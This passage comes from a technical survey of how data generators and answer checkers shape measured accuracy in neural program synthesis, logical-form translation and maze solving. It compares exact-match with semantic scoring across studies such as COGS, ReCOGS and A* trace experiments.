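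A filter cannot add anything the generator never produces. No setting of *ε* would have put one-action programs into the Karel data, which is why Shin and colleagues had to write a separate generator for them. The researcher also has to know which features matter. Evening out program length and nesting, for example, would not have revealed the problem with large piles of markers.

The large gains on new grids came from sampling the grids evenly in the first place. Shin and colleagues tested the filter itself on a simpler task, in which a network computes the last digit of an arithmetic expression. They evened out one feature at a time, such as the length of the expression or the number of brackets. This raised accuracy on a mixture of four kinds of expression by 1.2 to 6.7 percentage points, from starting scores of 78% and 84%.

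More varied training data lowered accuracy only slightly on the usual Karel problems. The network trained with extra action-only programs scored 71.8% on the original test set, compared with 73.5% without them.

The benefit for problems written by people is less clear. Shin and colleagues collected 36 exercises from programming courses. The original network solved four and the one trained on evenly varied grids solved seven. Many of the exercises had only one example, although both networks had always received five in training. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of examples during training, the networks solved 12 and 11 respectively. The varied grids no longer gave an advantage, possibly because the grids in these exercises resembled the original training grids.

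Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, tested the filter on programs that process lists of integers. Here the valid inputs depend so strongly on the program that the filter made the data only slightly more even. Networks trained on the filtered data still failed on many other kinds of input. They instead used an evolutionary algorithm to find ranges of list lengths and integers on which the current network did badly, then added problems from those ranges to its training data. This network did better than the others on two test sets designed to resemble examples that people write.

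Their method does not require researchers to guess the important features in advance, but it can search only the kinds of input they have described. Suh and Timen also point out that in ordinary evaluations, researchers who pick their own test sets may report good results simply because they missed the ones on which the network fails.

### Answers shorter than the references

A network's outputs can also differ systematically from its training programs. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on one million Karel problems, each written as text with five examples followed by the program. The programs contained only actions, with no loops or conditionals. The network learned to predict the next token throughout the text. After training, it wrote programs that fitted all five examples in 96.4% of new problems, but these programs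 were not tested on a sixth example.

The model's programs were shorter on average than those in the training set. Jin and Rinard take this as evidence against the view that language models can only repeat surface patterns in their training data. They report the same effect in a later version of the study, where the training programs had 6 to 10 actions. Over the second half of training, the model's outputs became correct more often while remaining shorter on average than the reference programs.

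The generator's probabilities can explain why the network tends to write short programs. The generator chooses each action at random from five, so if programs of six and eight actions are equally common overall, a particular six-action program is 25 times as likely as a particular eight-action one. When one of each fits the examples, the shorter program is more likely to be the one the generator recorded. A network that had learned the generator's frequencies perfectly and always gave its most probable answer would therefore tend to write programs shorter than the average reference. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that their decoding method, which takes the most probable token at each step, partly explains the result.

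A network that closely imitates the generator could therefore also prefer short programs, but imitation cannot explain how the network finds short programs that work. A random sequence of a few actions would rarely turn five different grids into the right results, so the 96.4% is much better evidence of learning than the difference in length.

#### Looking for the robot inside the network

Jin and Rinard also looked for evidence in the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each step as it writes a program. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers which way the robot would be facing in each of the five grids. The classifier's accuracy started at 25%, the chance level, and rose almost in step with the network's ability to write correct programs.

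The classifier might have worked out the robot's movements itself, if the hidden states contained only the starting grids and a list of the actions so far. To test this in the later version, Jin and Rinard gave the actions new meanings, computed where the robot would have gone, and trained new classifiers on the same hidden states. A list of actions alone should be as easy to interpret under the new meanings as under the old ones.

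| Meaning of the actions | Simple (linear) classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right turns swapped | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| All five actions changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

In this version the classifiers predicted the robot's direction, its position, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The original meanings gave the best results, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about what the actions do. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because its new meanings make four of the five actions turns, compared with two originally, so the robot's direction changes more often and is harder to follow. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the difference there is only two to six points.

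Jin and Rinard also checked whether the network had memorized intermediate results. The later training set had no programs with fewer than six actions, so it never showed the result of a program's first one to five actions. The larger classifier still read the robot's direction at those points with 87% to 89% accuracy, so the network had not simply stored these results from its training text. There were signs of some recall, since the simple classifier's accuracy on direction rose from 52% to 60% at the sixth action, where training examples begin.

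### New behaviour and new structure

Changing a generator can alter what the programs do, how they are written, or both. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, separated these effects using programs simpler than Karel's: formulas in a single variable *x*, with up to six operations such as addition, division, sine and square root. They listed all valid formulas, about seven million, and trained small transformers to recover a formula from 1,000 points on its graph. An output counted as correct only if it agreed with the reference formula at all 1,000 points, which is a much stricter test than agreement on six Karel grids.

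Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between any two programs in two ways. Structural distance compares small fragments of the formulas. Behavioural distance compares the shapes of their graphs, ignoring differences in height and vertical scale. They made three training sets of a million programs each. One spread its programs evenly over the possible structures, another spread them evenly over the possible behaviours, and the third, the diverse set, sampled evenly from groups of programs with the same behaviour. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt.

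| Trained on | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Even over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained evenly over behaviours had by far the best score on its own kind of test and the worst on the other two. Someone who tested each network only on data from its own generator would have chosen the least reliable one. The diverse network scored about 19% on all three tests.

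In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues tested networks outside the range of their training data. They used one of the two distances to find the centre of all the programs, trained on the 80% nearest to it, and tested on the remaining 20%. With behavioural distance, accuracy was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. With structural distance, it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger networks did better, but they were still less accurate outside the region defined by structural distance.

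Voigt and colleagues conclude that a transformer can produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar building blocks but has trouble producing unfamiliar structures. The first result is fairly strong evidence against pure copying, because the network could not have stored the graphs it succeeded on. The second is harder to interpret, because programs far from the structural centre may be more difficult. Training a network on both regions would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty. A reference program with an unfamiliar structure may also have an equivalent with a familiar one, which would count as correct. They report no exact-match scores, so it is unclear how often the networks produced such alternatives.

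The networks had at most eight layers and wrote each formula without intermediate reasoning. The scores therefore measure small solvers trained on one generator, not the limits of current language models.

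## Case: logical forms for English sentences

Unlike the six-grid Karel test, which overrated networks, exact-match accuracy can underrate a network that translates English into logic, because many different formulas express the same meaning. In the best-studied example, the COGS benchmark, transformers scored close to zero on some very simple sentences, partly because of the notation in the reference formulas.

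### The COGS benchmark

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested whether networks can interpret new combinations of familiar words and phrases. Their generator samples English sentences from a grammar and derives a logical formula for each. For "A cat smiled" the formula is

cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1).

This means there is a cat, x_1, and a smiling event, x_2, whose agent is x_1. The numbers are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero.

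The 24,155 training examples omit certain combinations by design. Some words, such as "hedgehog", appear only as the subject in training and as the object in the test. Other gaps concern sentence structure. The training set contains "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where a prepositional phrase describes the object, but no sentence like "The cake on the table burned", where one describes the subject. Training sentences also nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") and prepositional phrases at most two levels deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep. The test covers 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences for each.

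Kim and Linzen counted an output as correct only if it was identical to the reference. Their networks matched the reference for 96% to 99% of new sentences of familiar kinds. The transformer averaged 35% on the new combinations, and it scored zero or nearly zero on the three kinds with new structures.

### One meaning, many spellings

The formula "b or not (a and d)" has several different solutions, since *a* = false and *d* = false are different assignments. But an unambiguous English sentence has one meaning, so all correct formulas for it are logically equivalent. Changing x_1 to x_7 throughout, or swapping the two sides of an "AND", changes how the formula is written, not its meaning.

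Each sentence has only one solution, so a correct answer that differs from the reference is the same solution in another notation. A wide gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy therefore doesn't suggest that the network found solutions the generator never recorded, nor does a narrow gap suggest that it copied the generator's choice of solution.

In an extreme example from *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) took 105 reference formulas from FOLIO, a collection of English sentences with expert-written formulas, and reprinted them in a standard format. A theorem prover confirmed that all 105 kept their meaning, but 104 no longer matched their original strings. A program that only reprints formulas thus has an *E* of 1%, an *S* of 100% and a gap of 99 points.

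For a logic problem or an integral, the checker tests the answer against the problem itself. It cannot test a formula against an English sentence this way, so it checks whether the formula is equivalent to the reference formula. Semantic accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the references. However, a solver is less likely to be right by luck than in the logic cases, because any fixed formula is wrong for almost every sentence.

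### How the notation lowered the scores

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argue that incidental details of the COGS formulas caused much of the failure. They changed the notation or the training sentences, retrained the transformer and an LSTM from scratch, and compared accuracy with that on the original version.

| Change | Test sentences | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the letter and underscore from variables | Name known only as a subject, now an object | 74.4% → 91.9% | 5.3% → 5.1% |
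| The same | Name known only on its own, now an object | 62.4% → 81.1% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| Move some objects to the front | Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.0% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 8.1% |
| The same, plus filler words | The same | 0.0% → 20.5% | 0.0% → 8.7% |
| Add participle phrases | The same | 0.0% → 24.7% | 0.0% → 54.9% |
| Add participle phrases, written like prepositional ones | The same | 0.0% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 88.7% |

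The first change removes redundant symbols. COGS writes a variable as three tokens, "x", an underscore and a number, although the number alone identifies it. It writes names such as "Emma" without a variable. In the training formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. A network can become strongly biased towards writing "x" after a comma, even where a name belongs. Removing the redundant tokens spreads the probability over the different numbers. This helped the transformer but not the LSTM. The LSTM improved on other sentences when Wu and colleagues also removed the brackets.

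The numbering causes trouble when a prepositional phrase describes the subject. In training, these phrases describe only objects, which usually come late in the sentence, so their variables have high numbers. COGS also sorts the parts of a formula by number, so for "The cake on the table burned", the part that represents the cake being on the table must come directly after the nouns. This order never occurs in training, and none of the original network's outputs had it.

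To separate the effects of position and structure, Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences with prepositional phrases, then also added the filler word "um" to shift the position numbers. Accuracy rose from zero to about 20%. Neither change adds a prepositional phrase to a subject, so the rise is good evidence that the numbering had limited the transformer's accuracy.

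The rise to 82.7% is weaker evidence. The added participle phrases appear in sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", where they describe the subject. In the last row of the table, their formulas also use the same symbol as those for prepositional phrases. The network therefore gets direct examples of a structure very similar to the one being tested, which makes the test easier.

Another problem is that some deeply nested sentences are longer than any training sentence, so their formulas contain variable numbers that the network has never trained on. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and adjusted the numbers, without adding deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such examples, their networks far surpassed the best earlier results, which they list as 25% on nested clauses and 35% on nested prepositional phrases.

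#### Would a more lenient checker have been enough?

Ignoring variable numbers when checking answers would hardly have changed the original scores on nested sentences. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5% of the errors there had the right structure but the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the network ended the formula too early. The notation had impaired what the networks learned, so they gained the missing ability only after retraining. Training choices also mattered, as Wu and colleagues' transformer scored 81.3% across all the new combinations, even in the original notation, when trained for a fixed number of rounds without stopping early.

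Wu and colleagues also question whether the hardest test is fair. A learner that sees prepositional phrases attached only to objects could reasonably conclude that these phrases never describe subjects, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently. A network that follows this pattern is wrong by the benchmark's standard, even though the pattern is consistent with its training data.

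### Comparing meanings instead of strings

Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, removes the redundant tokens and adds the longer examples, moved objects and filler words. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones and writes each event separately from its agent, so "A cat smiled" could become

cat(31); smile(8) AND agent(8, 31).

Here cat 31 is the agent of smiling event 8. No network can predict the random numbers in the reference, so *E* is close to zero even for a perfect translator. The gap then nearly equals *S* and adds no information.

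Wu and colleagues therefore score outputs by semantic exact match. The checker looks for a one-to-one pairing of the variables in the output with those in the reference. It then renames the variables to match and compares the parts joined by "AND" as a set, ignoring order. For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because it uses different variables for the table and the sturdy thing.

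They state that this amounts to checking equivalence for the COGS language. The check is slightly stricter than equivalence when an output repeats itself. In ordinary logic two variables may refer to the same thing, so "cat(1) AND cat(2)" means the same as "cat(1)", but the two don't match because they have different numbers of variables.

In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) retrained the baseline transformer on a variant of ReCOGS that keeps the position numbers. The table shows its scores next to those Wu and colleagues report for their transformer on the original benchmark.

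| Test sentences | COGS, string match | ReCOGS with position numbers, semantic exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Deeply nested clauses | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| Deeply nested prepositional phrases | 8.4% | 40.2% |

Notation, training data and scoring all changed together, so these gains do not measure the effect of the checker alone. With random numbers, the transformer scored only 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4% on the first kind of sentence. Position numbers can therefore help as well as hurt, since they let a network copy a word's position instead of keeping track of an arbitrary label.

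Most of the remaining errors that Bruns analysed are real misreadings. In a sentence like "The girl beside the boy painted a cake", the network tends to make the boy the painter. Bruns looked at errors where the sentence had one verb with an agent to its left and the formula had a single wrong part. In 740 of these 767 errors, the network had named the noun in the prepositional phrase nearest the verb as the agent. Semantic exact match correctly rejects these answers. The analysis leaves out formulas with several mistakes, which are common.

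The failures do not come from a basic limit of transformers. Bruns hand-wrote a program in RASP, a language whose operations a transformer can carry out, and it scored 92.2% on these sentences. To find the agent, the program needed a special rule to ignore nouns after a preposition.

#### A notation that lost part of the meaning

Changing the notation can also make a test too easy. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier version of COGS without variables, on which networks scored much higher. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" as

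need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra)).

The formula doesn't link the two zebras, so it would also be true if one zebra needed a different zebra to walk. The notation cannot express "A zebra saw itself" either. A network can therefore match every reference formula in this version without learning to track which words refer to the same individual, which is one of the harder parts of interpreting a sentence. For this reason, Wu and colleagues consider the high scores partly illusory. They add that a variable-free notation could preserve these links.

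### Scoring with a theorem prover

Pairing up variables is enough to compare COGS formulas, which contain only "AND" and implicit claims of existence. With "not" and nested quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), equivalent formulas can differ much more in form. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) therefore used the theorem prover Vampire in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*. They counted an output as correct if the prover could derive the reference from the output and the output from the reference.

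Funakura and colleagues took their sentences from SICK, a set of sentence pairs that people have labelled for whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. A rule-based program generated the reference formulas. They kept a pair only if the prover's result on its two formulas matched the human label, which left 2,392 training and 2,580 test examples.

They trained two sizes of T5, a pretrained transformer, on the program's raw formulas and on a normalised version. Normalising moves all the quantifiers to the front and numbers the variables in a standard way. They also gave three OpenAI models five worked examples each, using only normalised formulas. The table includes a graph-matching score, which gives partial credit for the parts of a formula that overlap with the reference.

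| Model | Formulas | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Raw | 10.1% | 18.9% | 8.8 points | 10% | 54.4% |
| T5-Base | Raw | 32.2% | 63.4% | 31.2 points | 46% | 87.3% |
| T5-Small | Normalised | 41.1% | 43.9% | 2.8 points | 5% | 75.2% |
| T5-Base | Normalised | 67.4% | 68.9% | 1.5 points | 5% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Normalised | 32.8% | 49.3% | 16.5 points | 25% | 81.6% |
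| GPT-4.1 | Normalised | 27.8% | 47.4% | 19.6 points | 27% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | Normalised | 31.8% | 51.4% | 19.6 points | 29% | 80.3% |

Exact match underestimates the accuracy of all these models. For T5-Base on raw formulas, it marks almost half of the correct translations as wrong. Normalising the formulas more than doubles the network's *E* but raises *S* by only 5.5 points. The gap falls from 31 points to less than two, and *A* falls from 46% to 5%, mainly because there are fewer ways to write the same formula.

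T5-Small benefits in another way, since its *S* rises from 18.9% to 43.9%. Its share of malformed outputs falls from 24% with raw formulas to 1.8% after normalising. The notation therefore affected how well the smaller network learned, as well as how it was scored.

The OpenAI models have much larger gaps than T5-Base on the same formulas, but less of their output is correct. They probably learned less of the reference style from five examples than T5-Base did from thousands of training pairs. Funakura and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to the minimum, so its 51.4% is weak evidence of what current language models can do.

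Graph matching errs in the opposite direction by being too lenient. For "A man is riding a mechanical bull", T5-Base produced a formula in which a man is riding a bull and something, possibly not the bull, is mechanical. Most of its parts match the reference, so its graph score is high, but the two formulas are not equivalent. The overall score averages this partial credit, so a score of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the translations are right.

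Partial credit can also give different kinds of mistake the same score. Funakura and colleagues show that adding an unsupported "high" to "there is a jump" scores 0.5, as does labelling the eater as the thing eaten. The first formula still implies the reference, but the second does not.

### Temporal logic from English requirements

The same distinction matters in linear-time temporal logic. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to translate 447 English requirements into this logic. The prompt specified which letter stood for which statement, and the researchers used the model checker NuSMV to test whether each output was equivalent to the reference.

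Their "syntactic" score is the share of outputs that obey the grammar of the logic. This is different from exact-match accuracy, so subtracting it from the semantic score does not give the gap used here. The table shows results with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Well-formed | Equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Detailed text | 89.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Detailed text | 100.0% | 38.9% |
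| GPT-4o | Detailed text | 99.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Python | 97.7% | 60.8% |

GPT-4o mini always wrote a syntactically valid formula, but about three in five were wrong. It usually applied an operator such as "always" to too much or too little of the sentence. Danso and colleagues also found harmless differences. For "No more than one thread can have the lock", the usual formula is "not (*a* and *b*)", but a model may list the allowed cases instead. An equivalence check accepts the list if it is complete. All these models are now old, so the results don't measure how well today's models translate, but they do show how far the two scores can diverge.

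With the Python prompt, the model is asked to build the formula from predefined Python commands. Danso and colleagues conclude that this prompt improves translation substantially, because its average equivalence score was 46.2%, against 32.1% for the detailed text prompt. But those averages cover different models. In this experiment, the two highest-scoring models were given only the Python prompt, and the GPT models only the text prompt. With three worked examples, switching from text to Python raised Claude Sonnet's score from 28.3% to 33.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 23.5% to 23.8%, so the benefit may be much smaller than the gap between the averages.

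Claude Sonnet's score is doubtful. With the detailed prompt, 235 of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, 182 were not, and 458 checks gave no meaningful result. Leaving out the failed checks raises its score from 28% to 56%, slightly above GPT-4o's. The 875 checks are almost twice the number of requirements, which suggests that many of the failures came from the evaluation software rather than the translations.

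### When the checker is wrong

An equivalence check can reject a correct translation because it uses different predicates from the reference. For example, one formula may have "HoldingCompany(x)" where another has "Holding(x) and Company(x)", and a prover won't treat the two as equivalent by default. Suo and Emami examined 434 translations of FOLIO sentences by GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When the models chose their own predicate names, 71% to 78% of the translations used names that differed from the reference. A strict equivalence check accepted no translations with major errors, but it accepted only 58% of those that experts judged correct.

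Some of T5-Base's failures may be of this kind. Funakura and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 771 well-formed but rejected outputs by main error. About a third had a wrong predicate name, such as "loud" for "loudly". Funakura and colleagues regard the most frequent errors as real misinterpretations, but if every naming difference were harmless, *S* would be about 79% instead of 69%.

A prover can also run out of time, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of formulas with quantifiers whether they are equivalent. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) counts two formulas as equivalent only if the prover proves it within a time limit, so it may miss some equivalences. It also recomputes exact match and equivalence after aligning the predicate names, which separates naming errors from logical ones.

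Other checkers accept formulas they should reject. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) criticises a published "logical equivalence" score that gives each predicate a single truth value, whatever object it applies to, and so loses the difference between "every" and "some". In Suo and Emami's tests, the score was no better than chance at detecting swaps between the two.

Suo and Emami propose a checker that uses a prover to run many smaller tests. It uses the reference to derive statements that a correct translation must imply and others that it must not imply. Correct translations scored 0.80 on average, and those with major errors scored 0.20. However, one translation that had turned "if" into "if and only if" got a perfect score because none of the tests covered that mistake. A Karel test on a few grids can miss errors for the same reason.

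Even a perfect equivalence check gives wrong scores if the reference is wrong. Suo and Emami found errors in the reference formulas for 16 of their 150 sentences. A network that reproduced all 150 references would score 100% on both *E* and *S* despite translating 16 sentences wrongly. If it translated every sentence correctly, it would score only 89% on *S*.

One of the references that Funakura and colleagues print has a subtler flaw. The sentence is "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", but in the formula each of them sits on a bench, not necessarily the same one. A translation with a single shared bench would be closer to the English, but the prover would mark it as wrong because it implies the reference but not vice versa.

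## Case: maze paths with written-out search steps

The solvers in the earlier cases wrote only an answer. Researchers can also train a network to write out an algorithm's steps before its answer, so that a checker can test both. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes. Its networks sometimes wrote steps that broke the algorithm's rules and still gave a correct path, and networks trained on steps from unrelated mazes often found paths just as well. A correct path is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what the steps mean.

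### How A* search becomes training data

A* (pronounced "A star", unrelated to the measure *A*) finds a shortest path by keeping a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each open cell, it adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the moves still needed. In these mazes, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest total and opens that cell's free neighbours, until it closes the goal.

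The set-up comes from *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). Its generator turns 30% to 50% of a grid's cells into walls at random, picks a start and a goal, runs A* and records every operation in a trace. Each step in the trace takes five tokens. For example, "create 0 1 c1 c2" opens the cell at (0, 1), which is one move from the start and an estimated two from the goal. "Close" steps have the same form. The network receives the maze and learns to write the trace, then the path.

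Lehnert and colleagues found that traces helped most when there were 100,000 training examples or fewer. When A* always broke ties in the same way, the networks reproduced the trace and path exactly for more than 90% of test mazes. When A* broke ties at random, there was no single output to match. In that case, they generated 64 outputs per maze and counted the maze as solved if any output contained a shortest path, regardless of its trace, so the score does not measure whether the search steps were right.

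A maze can have several shortest paths, so exact-match and semantic accuracy can differ even when only the path is scored. In *Loopholing All the Way*, Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026) tested networks that fill in the solved grid without writing any search steps. One network found a shortest path in 77.7% of mazes, but they report that only 58.3% "of them" matched the recorded path. The gap between the two accuracies is 19 points if "them" means all the mazes, and 32 points if it means only the correct paths.

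### Two checkers and a small maze

Valmeekam and colleagues check the path and the trace separately. Their path checker accepts any path that moves between neighbouring free cells and ends at the goal, even if it is not the shortest.

The step checker replays the trace and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the whole trace if any step is malformed, opens a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't open. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the one the network wrote. None of the listed rules requires the network to close the cell with the lowest total, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would make.

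A 3 × 3 maze from Lehnert and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. The start is (0, 2), the goal is (1, 0), and the cell next to the start at (1, 2) is a wall. A* proceeds as follows:

1. It closes the start and opens (0, 1), its only free neighbour.
2. It closes (0, 1) and opens (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both have a total of 3.
3. It breaks the tie by closing (0, 0), and opens the goal.
4. It closes the goal and returns the path (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

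Here is what the two checkers would make of some invented changes to this output.

| Change | Path | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct | valid |
| Add "create 1 2 c1 c2" after closing the start | correct | invalid, because (1, 2) is a wall |
| Write the path through (1, 1) instead of (0, 0) | correct | invalid, because the steps lead to another path |
| Leave (0, 0) out of the path | wrong, because it moves diagonally | invalid, for the same reason |

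In the last two rows, every search step is legal. The checker rejects the trace only because it doesn't agree with the path.

### Correct paths after invalid steps

Valmeekam and colleagues trained two networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One network's mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which uses random walks to carve mazes without loops. The other network's mazes had randomly placed walls, as in the earlier work, and could contain loops.

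Both networks were tested on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also make mazes without loops, but Kruskal's mazes have many short dead ends, while depth-first search produces long corridors. The drunkard's walk digs out open caves.

| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: correct path | Of these, valid trace | Random-wall-trained: correct path | Of these, valid trace |
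|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

On mazes from their own generators, the Wilson-trained network produced an invalid trace before 2.3% of its correct paths, and the random-wall network did so before 18.9%. Some of the random-wall network's invalid traces may contain only legal steps and lead to a different correct path, since mazes with loops can have several.

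The exact rates are uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the Wilson-trained network's rate on depth-first mazes as 87.4% instead of 92.0%. For a second random-wall network, the valid-trace figures are all slightly below the correct-path figures (58.9% versus 64.9% on random-wall mazes). This suggests the valid-trace figures are shares of all mazes, although the table labels them as shares of correct paths. If so, only about 9% of that network's correct paths on random-wall mazes followed an invalid trace.

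A valid trace can also come with a wrong path. Across the five test sets, 8.2% of the Wilson-trained network's outputs had a valid trace that led to a different path from the one the network wrote. The written path was wrong in nearly all these cases, because a maze without loops has only one route between two cells, unless the path doubles back, and this network solved practically no mazes with loops. Only about 2% of its outputs had a correct path after an invalid trace. Semantic accuracy on the path therefore doesn't imply semantic accuracy on the steps, or vice versa.

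#### Longer searches and unfamiliar mazes

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

| Length of A* trace | Correct path | Of these, valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
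| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the longest searches, almost half of the correct paths followed an invalid trace, though there were only 81 correct paths. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in valid traces, even though longer traces offer more chances for a mistake. At the error rate per token implied by the second row, roughly 78% of the longest traces would have been valid.

As with integrals and Karel programs, accuracy depended heavily on the generator. A* works on any maze, but the network trained on Wilson mazes failed completely on caves and random walls. The rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and those of A* was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

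*Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion study, tests the Wilson-trained network on 100 grids where the start and goal lie in open space. A* solves these grids easily, but the network solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Wilson mazes contain no open areas, so unfamiliar input may explain part of this failure, but a network that had learned the general search procedure should have done much better.

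### Training on the steps of unrelated mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the content of the traces matters by swapping them among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The table gives path accuracy for networks trained on the original traces, on swapped traces and, for Wilson mazes, on paths alone.

| Test mazes | Wilson: path only | Wilson: original | Wilson: swapped | Random walls: original | Random walls: swapped |
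|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically wrote a plausible search of some other maze, then often a correct path through the given maze. A path this long is very unlikely to be correct by chance, so these networks must have computed it without writing out a valid search.

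For Wilson mazes, training with even unrelated traces worked much better than training on paths alone. The extra tokens may have given the network more computation before it had to write the path. Learning to predict traces may also have taught it which cells are neighbours. Training with rows of dots in place of traces could help separate these explanations, because dots contain no information about mazes.

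The benefit is less clear for random-wall mazes, where there is no path-only network for comparison. Lehnert and colleagues found that with enough training data, path-only networks caught up with the weakest trace-trained networks, so a path-only network might have done well on random-wall mazes too. The original traces may simply have been a hindrance there.

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Path accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped, but it recovered when they swapped all the traces. They suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

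#### A pretrained model

They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written in English.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Original traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

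These results conflict with the main experiment on the value of correct steps, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with it. Training on the original traces gave higher accuracy than training on the swapped ones for every kind of maze, by almost 23 points on depth-first mazes. Training on swapped traces was also worse than training without traces on four of the five kinds. After training on the original traces, all the model's correct paths through mazes without loops came after valid traces, but only about a third did in the caves.

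### Rewarding only the path

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct paths does not directly reward valid steps. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained the random-wall network this way, its path accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The newly solved mazes cannot account for all of this decline, because the share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%. By contrast, the Wilson-trained network's path accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces became slightly more reliable. The network trained on swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% path accuracy without writing any valid traces.

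### A follow-up with arithmetic problems

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports similar tests on synthetic school mathematics problems. Each step calculates one quantity from earlier ones, and a checker tests whether the step uses the right ones. The training problems needed at most 15 operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
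|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

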